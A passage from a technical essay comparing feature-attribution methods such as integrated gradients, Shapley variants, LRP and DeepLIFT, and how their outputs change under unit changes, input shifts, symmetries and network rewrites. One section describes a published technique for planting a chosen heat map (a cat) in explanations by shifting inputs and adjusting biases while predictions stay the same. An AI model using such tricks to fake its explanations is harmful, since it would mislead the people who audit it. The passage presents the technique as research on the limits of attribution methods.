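The idea comes from economics. Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* studies how to divide a joint cost among several goods, and one of its axioms requires the shares to stay the same when a good's unit changes. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, applied this axiom to attribution and added the shift. They required the scaling factor $c$ to be positive. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also allow negative $c$, so the attributions must stay the same under sign flips too. Integrated gradients meets this requirement.

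The usual argument for the axiom is that features rarely share a unit and no unit is the right one. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) gives the example of a weight, whose attribution should not fall when it is converted from pounds to kilograms or back. Sun and Sundararajan mention advertising costs, which can be quoted per thousand or per million views, and basketball accuracy, which can be scored from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. To justify invariance to shifts, they cite dimensionless physical quantities such as the Reynolds number, which they say have no canonical reference point. The axiom also appears in theorems stating that only one method is acceptable, though Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found gaps in the early proofs (*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, 2022).

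### Where integrated gradients depends on the encoding

When the shop records the side $u$ instead of the area, the straight path runs from $u=0$ to $u=2$. Halfway along, the side is 1 metre, so the area is 1 square metre instead of the 2 on the old path. The gradient with respect to the side is $2u x_2 = 2(2\alpha)(3\alpha) = 12\alpha^2$, which averages 4, so the side's attribution is $2\times 4 = 8$. The gradient with respect to the rate is $u^2 = 4\alpha^2$, which averages $\tfrac43$, so the rate's attribution is $3 \times \tfrac43 = 4$. The area gets a larger share of the 12 dollars than on the old path because most of it is added late, when the rate is already high.

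The sign of an attribution can change as well. Suppose that carpet costs the shop 1.75 dollars per square metre and that the model predicts profit, $x_1(x_2 - 1.75)$, which is 5 dollars for this carpet. Integrated gradients attributes −1 to the carpet's size and 6 to the rate if the shop records areas, but +1 to the size and 4 to the rate if it records sides. A manager could therefore read that the carpet's size lowered or raised the profit, depending on whether the model used its area or its side.

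Economists encountered this problem first. Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, proposed that cost shares should stay the same under essentially every increasing change of the measuring scales, a requirement called ordinality. The Aumann–Shapley rule, which is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, does not satisfy it. Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, repeat Sprumont's example of travelling to a destination from two places at distances $t_1$ and $t_2$. The cost is $t_1 + \sqrt{t_2} + t_1\sqrt{t_2}$. When both distances equal 1, the cost is 3, and the rule divides it into $\tfrac53$ and $\tfrac43$. If we measure each journey by its travel time instead, the formula becomes $t_1 + t_2 + t_1t_2$, and the shares are $\tfrac32$ each.

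Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a general rule that covers the carpet example. For a product of powers, measured from the baseline, integrated gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents. Their example is $x_1^{100}x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and both features equal to 2. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to $x_1$, which they consider equitable, and they consider the Shapley rule's equal split naive. But if the data recorded $v = x_1^{100}$ instead of $x_1$, the same model would be $v x_2$, and integrated gradients would also split the output equally. The exponent therefore reflects the model, rather than how the data were recorded, only if equal steps in $x_1$ represent equal differences in the world.

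### Baseline Shapley treats the numbers as labels

Baseline Shapley looks at only four carpets, the ones that combine the actual or baseline area with the actual or baseline rate:

$$f(0,0) = 0,\qquad f(4,0) = 0,\qquad f(0,3) = 0,\qquad f(4,3) = 12 .$$

Switching the area first adds nothing, and switching it second adds 12, so Baseline Shapley attributes the average, 6, to the area. The rate also gets 6. If the shop records side lengths instead of areas, the adjusted model gives the same prices for the same four carpets, so both attributions stay at 6. The method uses the numbers only to distinguish the actual value from the baseline, so any one-to-one recoding leaves the attributions unchanged, even one that replaces areas with code words. It also gives $\tfrac32$ and $\tfrac32$ in Sprumont's example under either encoding, and −1 and 6 for the carpet's profit.

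With two features, the baseline and the input can be drawn as opposite corners of a rectangle. Baseline Shapley moves between them along the edges, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. Stretching, shifting or flipping an axis leaves the edges as edges and the diagonal straight. A nonlinear change to an axis also leaves the edges as edges, but it bends the diagonal.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe another connection between integrated gradients and Shapley values, which shows where integrated gradients needs equal steps. They divide each feature's move from baseline to input into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and compute Shapley values. For smooth functions, each feature's total approaches its integrated gradients attribution as $m$ grows. Steps that are equal in area are unequal in side, so the two encodings create different players.

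The two methods returned the same attributions, 6 and 6, in the first four rows of the table, but they do not always agree. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that the methods agree on any plain product of features. In simulations with fitted networks, they judge the differences not excessively big and regard the choice as a matter of convenience. They favour baseline Shapley because it also works for tree-based models, which have no usable gradients. Sun and Sundararajan, however, prove that the two methods agree only on sums of terms that are each either a product of distinct features or a function of one feature. Recording the side turns $x_1x_2$ into $u^2x_2$, which is outside this class, so the agreement also depends on the encoding.

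Ignoring the size of the steps is a drawback when that size is meaningful. Suppose two people invest 5 dollars and 1 dollar in a fund that returns the cube of the total, $6^3 = 216$. Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that integrated gradients attributes 180 and 36, in the same 5-to-1 ratio as the investments, while baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46. Many people would want the proportional split, because both investors put in the same kind of dollar. Wang and Zhu report that ordinality and proportional sharing are incompatible for any method that gives nothing to unused features and adds up correctly when two cost functions are added. Their own method satisfies both properties by giving up the second condition. Anyone who keeps both conditions has to decide whether equal steps in a feature mean equal amounts of something, as they do for dollars but may not for a satisfaction score from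 1 to 5.

### Conditional expectations and how people estimate them

Conditional-expectation Shapley averages over cases that match the input on some features. Two carpets with the same area still match after any one-to-one recoding of area, so the method's attributions should not change. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove this for smooth recodings with smooth inverses. They add that the result holds if one converts the existing model to accept the recoded inputs, but not if one retrains it on the recoded data, because retraining on different numbers usually produces a different model.

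The exact method can give every feature the same attribution when the features are measured quantities. If no other case in the data shares any of the input's values, fixing any one feature singles out the input. The first feature in each order then receives the whole attribution, so the average over orders is the same for every feature. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset is enough to cause this.

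In practice, researchers therefore count cases as matching when their values are close, which makes the result depend on the feature's scale again. Sundararajan and Najmi match values that differ by less than a fixed fraction of the feature's standard deviation. Affine changes to the feature preserve these matches, but nonlinear changes may not. Amoukou and colleagues group each continuous feature's values into deciles, which any increasing transformation preserves. Two programs that estimate the same quantity can thus require different scale types.

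Indifference to notation also has a side effect when two features carry the same information. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows that two features that determine each other have equal Shapley values when importance is measured over a whole population. This holds even in an example where the function's gradients with respect to the two features are very unequal. For a single prediction, the same effect can make conditional-expectation Shapley credit an unused feature, as it did with the model that squares its second feature and does not use its first.

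### The scale type behind each method

We can match each method to the weakest scale on which its whole list of attributions stays the same. The gradient needs a fixed unit but no particular zero, like a calendar whose users agree on the length of a year but not on which year came first. Measurement theorists call this a difference scale, which is not one of Stevens's four types.

The last three columns list which statements about the attributions remain true when the user knows less about the features. "All" means the sign of an attribution, the ranking of two features and the ratio of their attributions. The columns list a statement only if it remains true for every model and every input.

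| Method | Scale type it presupposes | The unit is arbitrary | The unit and zero are arbitrary | Only the order is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Difference | Sign | Sign | Sign |
| Gradient times input | Ratio | All | None | None |
| Integrated gradients, carried baseline | Interval | All | All | None |
| Baseline Shapley, carried baseline | Nominal | All | All | All |
| Conditional-expectation Shapley, exact | Nominal | All | All | All |

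Two entries need a qualification. The gradient keeps its sign under an increasing recoding unless the conversion is flat at that point, where the gradient becomes zero. Integrated gradients does keep its sign under increasing recodings if raising the feature can only push the output in one direction, as with the carpet's price. The profit example lacks this property because a larger carpet loses money when the rate is below 1.75.

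The table omits LRP and DeepLIFT because their results can also depend on how the network implements the conversion. Sarpong and Commey describe attribution methods by five choices that researchers ought to report, including the reference and the path. A path that is straight in one encoding can be curved in another, so researchers who report the path also need to report the encoding.

### Mixing the features

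So far each re-encoding has changed one feature at a time. The function $x_1x_2$ also gives the area of a rectangle with sides 4 and 3, and someone might describe that rectangle by the sum of its sides, $s = x_1 + x_2 = 7$, and their difference, $d = x_1 - x_2 = 1$. Nothing is lost, since $x_1 = (s+d)/2$ and $x_2 = (s-d)/2$. The adjusted model is

$$\tilde f(s, d) = \frac{s^2 - d^2}{4}.$$

Its output is still 12 and the carried baseline is still $(0,0)$. Baseline Shapley now needs these values:

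$$\tilde f(0,0) = 0,\qquad \tilde f(7,0) = 12.25,\qquad \tilde f(0,1) = -0.25,\qquad \tilde f(7,1) = 12 .$$

Switching $s$ adds 12.25 and switching $d$ subtracts 0.25, regardless of order. Their attributions are therefore 12.25 and −0.25, whereas the original features received 6 each.

The new list is sensible, but it measures something different. The 12.25 is the area of a square with the same perimeter, whose sides are 3.5, and the −0.25 is the change in area from not being square. Changing the method would not make the two lists agree. The adjusted model is a function of $s$ plus a function of $d$, and Sun and Sundararajan prove that all methods give the same attribution on such functions if they account for the whole change, give nothing to unused features, and add the attributions of two functions when the functions are added. Integrated gradients also gives 12.25 and −0.25.

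The gradient changes too, from $(3, 4)$ to $(3.5, -0.5)$, but we can convert one list into the other, since the new entries are half the sum and half the difference of the old ones. This property is called equivariance, and it means that a user of the gradient loses no information by choosing one description over the other. In general, Baseline Shapley values can't be converted this way, because the second calculation depends on the output for a square with sides of 3.5, which the first does not use.

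Mixed features are common in business data. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search pages and on other websites. The price of a search click rises from 1 dollar to 2, while the number of search clicks stays at 100. The price of a click on other sites rises from 1 cent to 2, and the number of those clicks grows from 100 to 10,000. Total spending rises from 101 to 400 dollars. If the features are the two prices and the two numbers of clicks, baseline Shapley attributes 150.50 dollars of the increase to prices. If the features are the average price per click and the total number of clicks, it attributes about −2,397 dollars to price, because most clicks are now the cheaper kind and the average price has fallen from 50.5 cents to about 4. Sun and Sundararajan consider the first answer more meaningful, since both prices doubled. Both calculations apply the formula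 correctly, so that judgement comes from knowing the business.

Splitting a feature has similar effects. Programmers often replace a categorical feature, such as a carpet's colour, with several yes-or-no columns. Amoukou and colleagues show that these columns' attributions generally do not sum to the original feature's attribution, and that the other features' attributions also change because there are more players. In their example with a linear model, even the sign of the columns' total depended on the encoding. They solve this by switching all of a feature's columns together, as a single player, which restores the original attributions. This requires knowing which columns belong together, and the function $f$ does not contain that information.

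## The view that an explanation should follow the model's response to input changes

If a change to the input makes no difference to a model, it should make no difference to the explanation either. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues proposed this as a requirement called input invariance, under which an attribution method must "mirror the sensitivity of the model with respect to transformations of the input". They meant it to accompany an older requirement, implementation invariance, under which two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must receive identical attributions. Implementation invariance does not apply when inputs are re-encoded, because a network adjusted to accept the new encoding is a different function of its input numbers.

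### A shift that the network cancels

Take one unit in a network's first layer, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, known as its bias. For an input $x$ it computes $w\cdot x + b$. Now add the same list of constants $m$ to every input and subtract $w\cdot m$ from the bias:

$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b .$$

The unit's value is unchanged. If we adjust every first-layer unit in this way, the later layers receive the same inputs as before. The adjusted network $f_2$ therefore satisfies $f_2(x+m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$, and its gradient at $x+m$ equals that of $f_1$ at $x$, because $m$ is a constant shift.

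This makes a strong case for input invariance. The two networks have the same weights, and when each processes its own version of a picture, they have the same hidden activations, gradients and output. If an explanation method returns two different heat maps, the difference can't describe anything the networks did differently. People also often make this kind of shift when they prepare data, by adding or subtracting a constant.

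Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on a black background. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then changed only the first-layer biases to make a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

The gradient gave identical heat maps for the two networks, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which look for the input patterns that activate hidden units. The table shows the results for the methods that divide up the output, under the uniform shift and two patterned shifts described below.

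| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard or cat shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Map changed | Map changed |
| LRP | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Map changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

Averaging a method's results over many noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, did not change whether the method passed the uniform shift test.

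Kindermans and colleagues add that the three methods that gave identical maps would fail if the two networks had different weights, even if their predictions were identical. This is wrong for the plain gradient, which depends only on the function the network computes. For this reason, *Same Function, Different Gradients*, which tests changes to weights instead of inputs, leaves input gradients out of its audit.

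### Why a black baseline passes one shift and fails another

The black baseline is a uniform image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset. The uniform shift changes that value from 0 to −1, which represents black in the new coding, so the baseline shifts with the data.

This arrangement fails if the shift is a checkerboard that adds 1 to the pixels in alternate squares and nothing to the rest. An empty black background then consists of squares of 1s and squares of 0s. The smallest value in the dataset is still 0, so the baseline is still 0 everywhere. The background therefore differs from the baseline by 1 in alternate squares, and a checkerboard appears in the heat map.

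To show that someone could exploit this, Kindermans and colleagues worked backwards from the heat map they wanted. The shift changes the pixel value but not the gradient, so gradient times input gives pixel $i$ a chosen score $s_i$ if

$$(x_i + m_i)\,\frac{\partial f_1(x)}{\partial x_i} = s_i, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m_i = \frac{s_i}{\partial f_1(x)/\partial x_i} - x_i .$$

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.3 and a gradient of 2, and the desired score is 1. Shifting the pixel by $1/2 - 0.3 = 0.2$ raises it to 0.5, and multiplying that by the gradient gives 1.

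The desired heat map was a hand-drawn cat. They calculated the shift from a single digit, added it to every input, and adjusted the biases so that no prediction changed. They also limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction, because otherwise the explanation would have shown only the cat. Even with this limit, the cat was visible in the explanation of the digit. It also appeared with LRP and both versions of integrated gradients, although the formula targets only gradient times input.

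PatternAttribution was the exception. LRP divides a unit's relevance in proportion to $w_i x_i$, which a shift changes. PatternAttribution divides it in proportion to $w_i a_i$, where $a$ describes how the inputs vary together with the unit's value $y$ across the dataset. For a linear unit,

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,y]}{w\cdot \mathrm{cov}[x,y]} ,$$

and adding a constant to every $x$ leaves a covariance as it was. The argument is weaker for ReLU units. Their formula replaces the covariance with $E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]$, where $E_+$ averages only over cases in which $y$ is positive. A shift adds $m\,(E_+[y] - E[y])$ to this, which is not zero if the unit is sometimes off. For such units the maps are sure to match only if both networks use the same $a$, computed once.

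### The reply about the baseline

A picture of zeros is all black in the first coding and all white in the second. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore compares the digit with a black picture in one run and a white picture in the other, so we should expect the attributions to differ. For example, a background pixel has zero attribution in the first run because it equals the baseline, but it may have nonzero attribution in the second, where it differs from the baseline.

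If we transform the baseline along with the data, integrated gradients gives the same attributions after any affine change. This includes the uniform shift, the checkerboard and the cat, so every failure of integrated gradients in these experiments comes from leaving the baseline unchanged. In the original coding, the zero baseline in the cat experiment corresponds to the picture $-m$. The resulting heat map correctly compares the digit with that picture, but nobody would choose it as a reference.

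The reply works less well for gradient times input and LRP, whose formulas fix the reference point at zero. It also assumes that the user knows what the shift was. Kindermans and colleagues point out that in their image tests they knew how the data had been prepared, and a person could look at the result. Anyone would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but it is unclear how a person would notice a similar manipulation in a model of sound or language.

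They suggest a partial remedy. Many of the methods pass if users normalize the data to remove the shift before computing attributions. Subtracting each pixel's average over the dataset would do this, since the average also shifts by $m$. Zero then represents the average picture in either coding, so the baseline in effect shifts with the data. Kindermans and colleagues consider this far from a systematic solution, because it would not remove other transformations. For instance, converting area to side length is nonlinear, so subtracting an average does not undo it.

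*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, cites the 2017 result as one reason to doubt that attribution methods are reliable. When safety is at stake, it recommends them only for triage, debugging and initial audits. The survey describes some methods as sensitive to input transformations that have no effect on the model. This is true of gradient times input, but it is true of integrated gradients only when the baseline is not transformed along with the input.

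### From shifted codes to symmetric models

Adding a constant to the pixel values represents the same picture with different numbers. In 2023, Crabbé and van der Schaar extended the principle to changes that can produce a different picture, as long as the model's output stays the same. They consider a group $G$ of transformations, which is a set that includes a transformation that changes nothing, an inverse for every transformation, and the result of applying any two in succession. The model $f$ is invariant under $G$, meaning that $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ and every $g$ in $G$.

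As with the shifted heartbeat recordings, an attribution $e$ should then be equivariant, $e(gx) = g\,e(x)$, and a list of influential training examples should be invariant, $e(gx) = e(x)$. A list of the human concepts the model has detected, such as "has a foot", should be invariant too.

Since few methods satisfy these equations exactly, Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how nearly they do so:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} \cos\big(e(gx),\; g\,e(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Inv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} \cos\big(e(gx),\; e(x)\big).$$

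Here $|G|$ is the number of transformations, and $\cos(a,b) = a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$ measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. A cosine of 1 means one list is a positive multiple of the other, so all signs, rankings and ratios agree. For yes-or-no labels, the fraction of matching labels replaces the cosine. Suppose a row of three pixels has attributions $(3,1,0)$. After a shift of one place to the right, an equivariant method returns $(0,3,1)$. A method that returns $(0,1,3)$ instead has a cosine of $6/10 = 0.6$ for that shift.

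The tests covered several kinds of data:

| Data | Transformations | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, 187 time steps each | Shifts in time, wrapping round at the end | Convolutional network |
| Molecules | Renumbering the atoms | Graph neural network |
| 3D objects, 1,000 points each | Reordering the points | Deep Set |
| Film reviews | Reordering the words | Bag-of-words network |
| Pictures of clothing | Shifts | Convolutional network |
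| Colour photographs (two collections) | Quarter turns and reflections | Convolutional networks, only roughly invariant |

Renumbering a molecule's atoms changes only the notation, whereas moving a shirt across a picture changes what the picture shows. The scores treat both changes the same way because neither changes the model's output.

### Which methods respect the symmetry

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested six attribution methods, four methods that rank training examples, and two that detect concepts. They used between 433 and 1,000 test cases per dataset. Some of the groups contained far more than $10^{32}$ transformations, so for the molecules and the 3D objects they drew 50 at random for each case.

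They also proved which methods must pass. For the gradient the argument is short. Let $T$ be the matrix that carries out a transformation. Differentiating $f(Tx) = f(x)$ gives

$$T^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla f(Tx) = \nabla f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla f(Tx) = (T^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\,\nabla f(x).$$

If $T$ only reorders the features, $(T^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$ equals $T$, so the gradient is reordered in the same way. Other transformations can change the gradient differently from the input. For example, if a model ignored overall brightness, so that $f(2x) = f(x)$, doubling the pixel values would halve the gradient.

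Integrated gradients passes under the same condition if the transformations also leave the baseline unchanged. An all-black baseline stays black when shifted. A picture of a particular shirt changes, so the user has to shift it along with the input, as in the constant-shift experiments.

Gradient Shap and feature permutation consistently failed. Both use random baselines, which need not respect the symmetry. For five pictures of clothing that Crabbé and van der Schaar chose to illustrate the problem, the cosine between the expected and actual Gradient Shap maps was between 0.06 and 0.21. Some of that mismatch may come from the randomness rather than the shift, since two runs on the same unshifted picture could also differ if each used new random baselines.

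Methods that rank training examples using the model's loss always passed, because the loss depends on the input only through the model's output, which the transformation does not change. Methods that compare hidden activations passed only when they used a layer that was itself invariant. On another set of photographs, ranking training examples by the similarity of their activations scored 0.98 with a late layer and 0.64 with an early one.

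Researchers more often test robustness by changing the input slightly and checking whether the explanation changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two tests on 1,000 heartbeats and found only a loose relationship, with correlations from −0.23 to −0.62 depending on the method. They also doubt the reasoning behind the small-change test, because a tiny but well-chosen change to the input can completely change a model's output, and the explanation should then change too. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) addresses this problem with a measure that considers whether the model's outputs are similar as well as whether the inputs are close. This follows the model's response more directly, but similar outputs can have different causes. A model can assign a 90% probability to "cat" because of the ears in one photograph and the tail in another, and the two heat maps should then differ.

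### Averaging over the group

A method that fails can be repaired. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the explanation of one input by the average over all its transformed versions:

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} e(gx).$$

Transforming $x$ first only changes the order of the terms, so the average stays the same. They tried this on concept detectors for heartbeats and clothing. Invariance rose steadily as they averaged over more transformations, and became perfect when they included the whole group.

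They warn against reading the average as a corrected explanation of the single input. If a detector finds "shoe" in 70 of 100 shifted versions of a picture, the average of 0.7 describes the whole set of shifted pictures. They prefer methods that are invariant by design, and think averaging makes sense only when the model itself is invariant.

The formula produces invariance, so applying it to attributions would be a mistake. If we shift the three-pixel list $(3,1,0)$ to every position and average, each pixel gets $\tfrac43$, and the list no longer shows where anything is. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses the term trivial invariance for explanations that stay the same because they are constant by construction. For an attribution, one has to undo each transformation before averaging:

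$$e_{\text{eq}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} g^{-1} e(gx).$$

### When symmetry forces a tie

Even perfect equivariance can lead to an arbitrary explanation. Some molecules have two identical groups of atoms in matching positions, so a renumbering $g$ can swap the groups and leave the molecule unchanged. Then $gx = x$, and equivariance requires $e(x) = g\,e(x)$, so the two groups must have equal scores.

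Chemists, however, usually see only the highest-scoring bonds, and a short list may have room for just one of the groups. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, examined 25 molecules with two interchangeable nitro groups. Integrated gradients always gave both groups the same total score. Yet in 6 of the molecules, the top ten bonds included only one of the groups, and the bonds' storage order determined which. Swapping in the other group changed the model's output by no more than rounding error.

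The sample is small, but symmetric molecules are common. Xu and colleagues found a relevant symmetry in 93.4% of the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity, a standard dataset that Crabbé and van der Schaar also used. Xu and colleagues recommend always reporting interchangeable bonds together, which added 0.43 bonds per molecule to the explanation.

Their experiments also show that the relevant symmetries are those of the model, which may differ from the ones a chemist would recognize. A network that does not read bond types cannot distinguish the two oxygen atoms of a nitro group, although a standard structural drawing does. When Xu and colleagues gave a network the bond types, it learned to separate 99.7% of such pairs in one dataset but only 13.9% in another. The bond types were available in both cases, so one has to test a trained model to find out what it ignores.

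*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) goes further and proposes symmetry as the definition of interpretability. It requires, among other things, that a person who translates an input into familiar terms and reasons from there should reach the same answer as someone who runs the network and translates its output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that such a framework doesn't make clear how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. For attributions, at least, the cat and nitro group examples show concrete failures. In the cat example, a broken invariance lets someone plant a false explanation. In the nitro group example, the attribution is symmetric but the summary of it is not.

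### Models that are only roughly symmetric

Most real networks have no exact symmetry of this kind. A network may learn to recognize shirts in any position because its training pictures included shifted copies, but its output will still vary slightly with position. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained networks like this and found that the predictions were almost invariant but the attributions were much less equivariant. In one of the photograph networks, the predictions stayed nearly invariant throughout training while the equivariance of the gradient fell sharply. On the further set of photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.87, DeepLIFT 0.85 and Gradient Shap 0.81, while the loss-based rankings of training examples scored 0.99.

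They accept that the explanation of a roughly symmetric model should not be exactly symmetric, but they expect a faithful one to keep a high score. A small example shows why this can fail. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\,\sin\big(1000\,(x_1-x_2)\big).$$

Swapping the two features never changes the output by more than 0.02. But the ripple is steep, and the gradient at the input $(1,1)$ is $(11,-9)$. Integrated gradients from the baseline $(0,0)$ also gives 11 and −9, because the gradient is the same along the diagonal. Swapping the features doesn't change the input $(1,1)$, so an equivariant method must give both features the same score. Both methods have an equivariance score of about 0.01.

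The gradient is nevertheless correct. At that point, slightly increasing the first feature raises the output at a rate of 11, and slightly increasing the second lowers it at a rate of 9. The model's slopes are asymmetric even though its outputs are nearly symmetric, so a low score here is not evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

Baseline Shapley gives 1.008 and 0.992 for the same input. It averages differences between pairs of outputs, so a reordering of the features that changes no output by more than $\varepsilon$ and keeps the baseline the same changes no attribution by more than $2\varepsilon$. An explanation should therefore be nearly symmetric under such a reordering if it describes the effect of replacing whole features, but need not be if it describes the effect of small changes.

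It is also hard to determine how symmetric a model is. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) compared several measures on networks that process 3D points. One measure calculates how much a network's features change under a slight rotation, relative to their size. It ranked a provably equivariant network last and an untrained network first, because the untrained network's features were almost the same for every input.

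One response is to average the asymmetry away. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) do this for vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and often produce heat maps with a visible grid. They rotate the picture by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, add a little noise, compute an attribution and rotate the attribution back. They repeat this 50 times and average the results. They also discard the part of the gradient that reflects how the network's internal weighting of patches would change with the input.

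The resulting maps are cleaner and did well in tests. On one of four standard networks, the highest-scoring point fell inside the right object 65.8% of the time, against 53.8% for the best competing method. On another, the lead was only 1.8 percentage points, and a competitor placed more of its total attribution inside the object. These tests check whether an explanation highlights the object, but the model may have relied on something else. A deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. When Wróbel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the model's confidence fell least with their method.

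Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns they suppress contribute to the model's behaviour. In the example above, averaging over the swap turns $(11,-9)$ into $(1,1)$. This describes the model well if the ripple is an unimportant accident, but hides a real property if it isn't. The user also has to decide how far to rotate. They chose 20 degrees because the model's probabilities changed little within that range, and they leave a way to choose the angle automatically to future work. Their last step multiplies the averaged result by the pixel values, so the constant shift from 2017 would still change the map.

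Another approach is to describe how the model changes under the transformation instead of removing the change. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for hidden activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into a larger set of simpler features. If the network is not invariant to rotation, the same object has different activations at different angles, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate feature for each angle. The paper's version assumes that rotating the picture changes the activations approximately linearly, so one feature and one linear transformation can replace the separate features.

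## The view that only the input-output function should matter

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that if two networks give the same output for every possible input, an attribution method should give them the same attributions. Attributing an output to input features means assigning them credit or blame for it, and this definition doesn't refer to how the network computes the output. In the terms of measurement theory, they treat every change of weights that preserves the function as an admissible transformation.

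They listed the properties a good method should have and looked for a method with all of them, because no experiment they could think of separated the method's faults from those of the model or the altered data. The common test of altering the pixels with the highest attributions can mislead, because the altered picture may look unlike anything in the training data, and the model's score may drop for that reason alone. Checking whether the attribution falls on the object penalizes a method for correctly reporting that the network used the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

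### Six axioms and the reasons for them

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature's attribution is not zero | Nothing else can account for the change |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions | Credit for an output does not depend on how the network computes it |
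| Completeness | The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ | The list accounts for the whole change, which matters when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output has zero attribution | The model does not use it |
| Linearity | The attributions for $a f_1 + b f_2$ are $a$ times those for $f_1$ plus $b$ times those for $f_2$ | If a model averages the outputs of two others, its attributions should average theirs |
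| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their attributions are equal | They play the same role |

The gradient fails sensitivity where the function goes flat. Guided Backprop fails it because it discards negative signals on their way back through a ReLU. Take the network

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

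With $x_1$ fixed at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as $x_2$ rises from 0 to 2. Guided Backprop nevertheless gives $x_2$ an attribution of zero for every input.

Any method computed from the function alone satisfies implementation invariance, even one that assigns zero to every feature. The axiom rules out methods that depend on the network's layers, and the other five axioms are needed to narrow down the rest.

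### Why layered methods can disagree about one function

If an input $x$ affects the output $f$ through a hidden quantity $h$, the chain rule states that

$$\frac{df}{dx} = \frac{df}{dh}\cdot\frac{dh}{dx} .$$

The left side depends only on the input-output function, while the right side passes through the network. The two sides are always equal, even with many hidden units, provided we add up the products for all of them. Working backwards through the layers therefore gives the same gradient whatever layers compute the function.

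LRP and DeepLIFT replace these slopes with ratios of finite changes. In a chain with only one quantity at each stage, the ratios also multiply correctly, because the change in $h$ cancels:

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta x} = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta x} .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues mistakenly print a version of this equation with a "not equal" sign. The problem arises only when a unit has two or more inputs, because the method must then divide a finite change among them. Many divisions add up to the right total, and the network's layout determines which one the method returns.

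Their own example shows this. It compares the network above with

$$g(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks compute the same function because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ when $x_1$ is at least 1, and both networks output zero when $x_1$ is less than 1. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(3,1)$, and we can apply DeepLIFT's basic rule to this change in each network.

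In the first network, the last ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1, but its output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions passing through it. Since $x_1$ raised that ReLU's input by 3 and $x_2$ lowered it by 1, their attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, an earlier ReLU handles $x_1$ alone and turns its rise of 3 into a rise of 2. The last ReLU then passes everything on unchanged, so the attributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

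Sundararajan and Najmi give an even simpler example using Deep SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee that applies Shapley values one layer at a time. The function is $x_1x_2x_3$, every feature is 1, and every baseline value is 0, so there is an output of 1 to divide among the features.

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer, computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
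| Layer by layer, computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Baseline Shapley from the function alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

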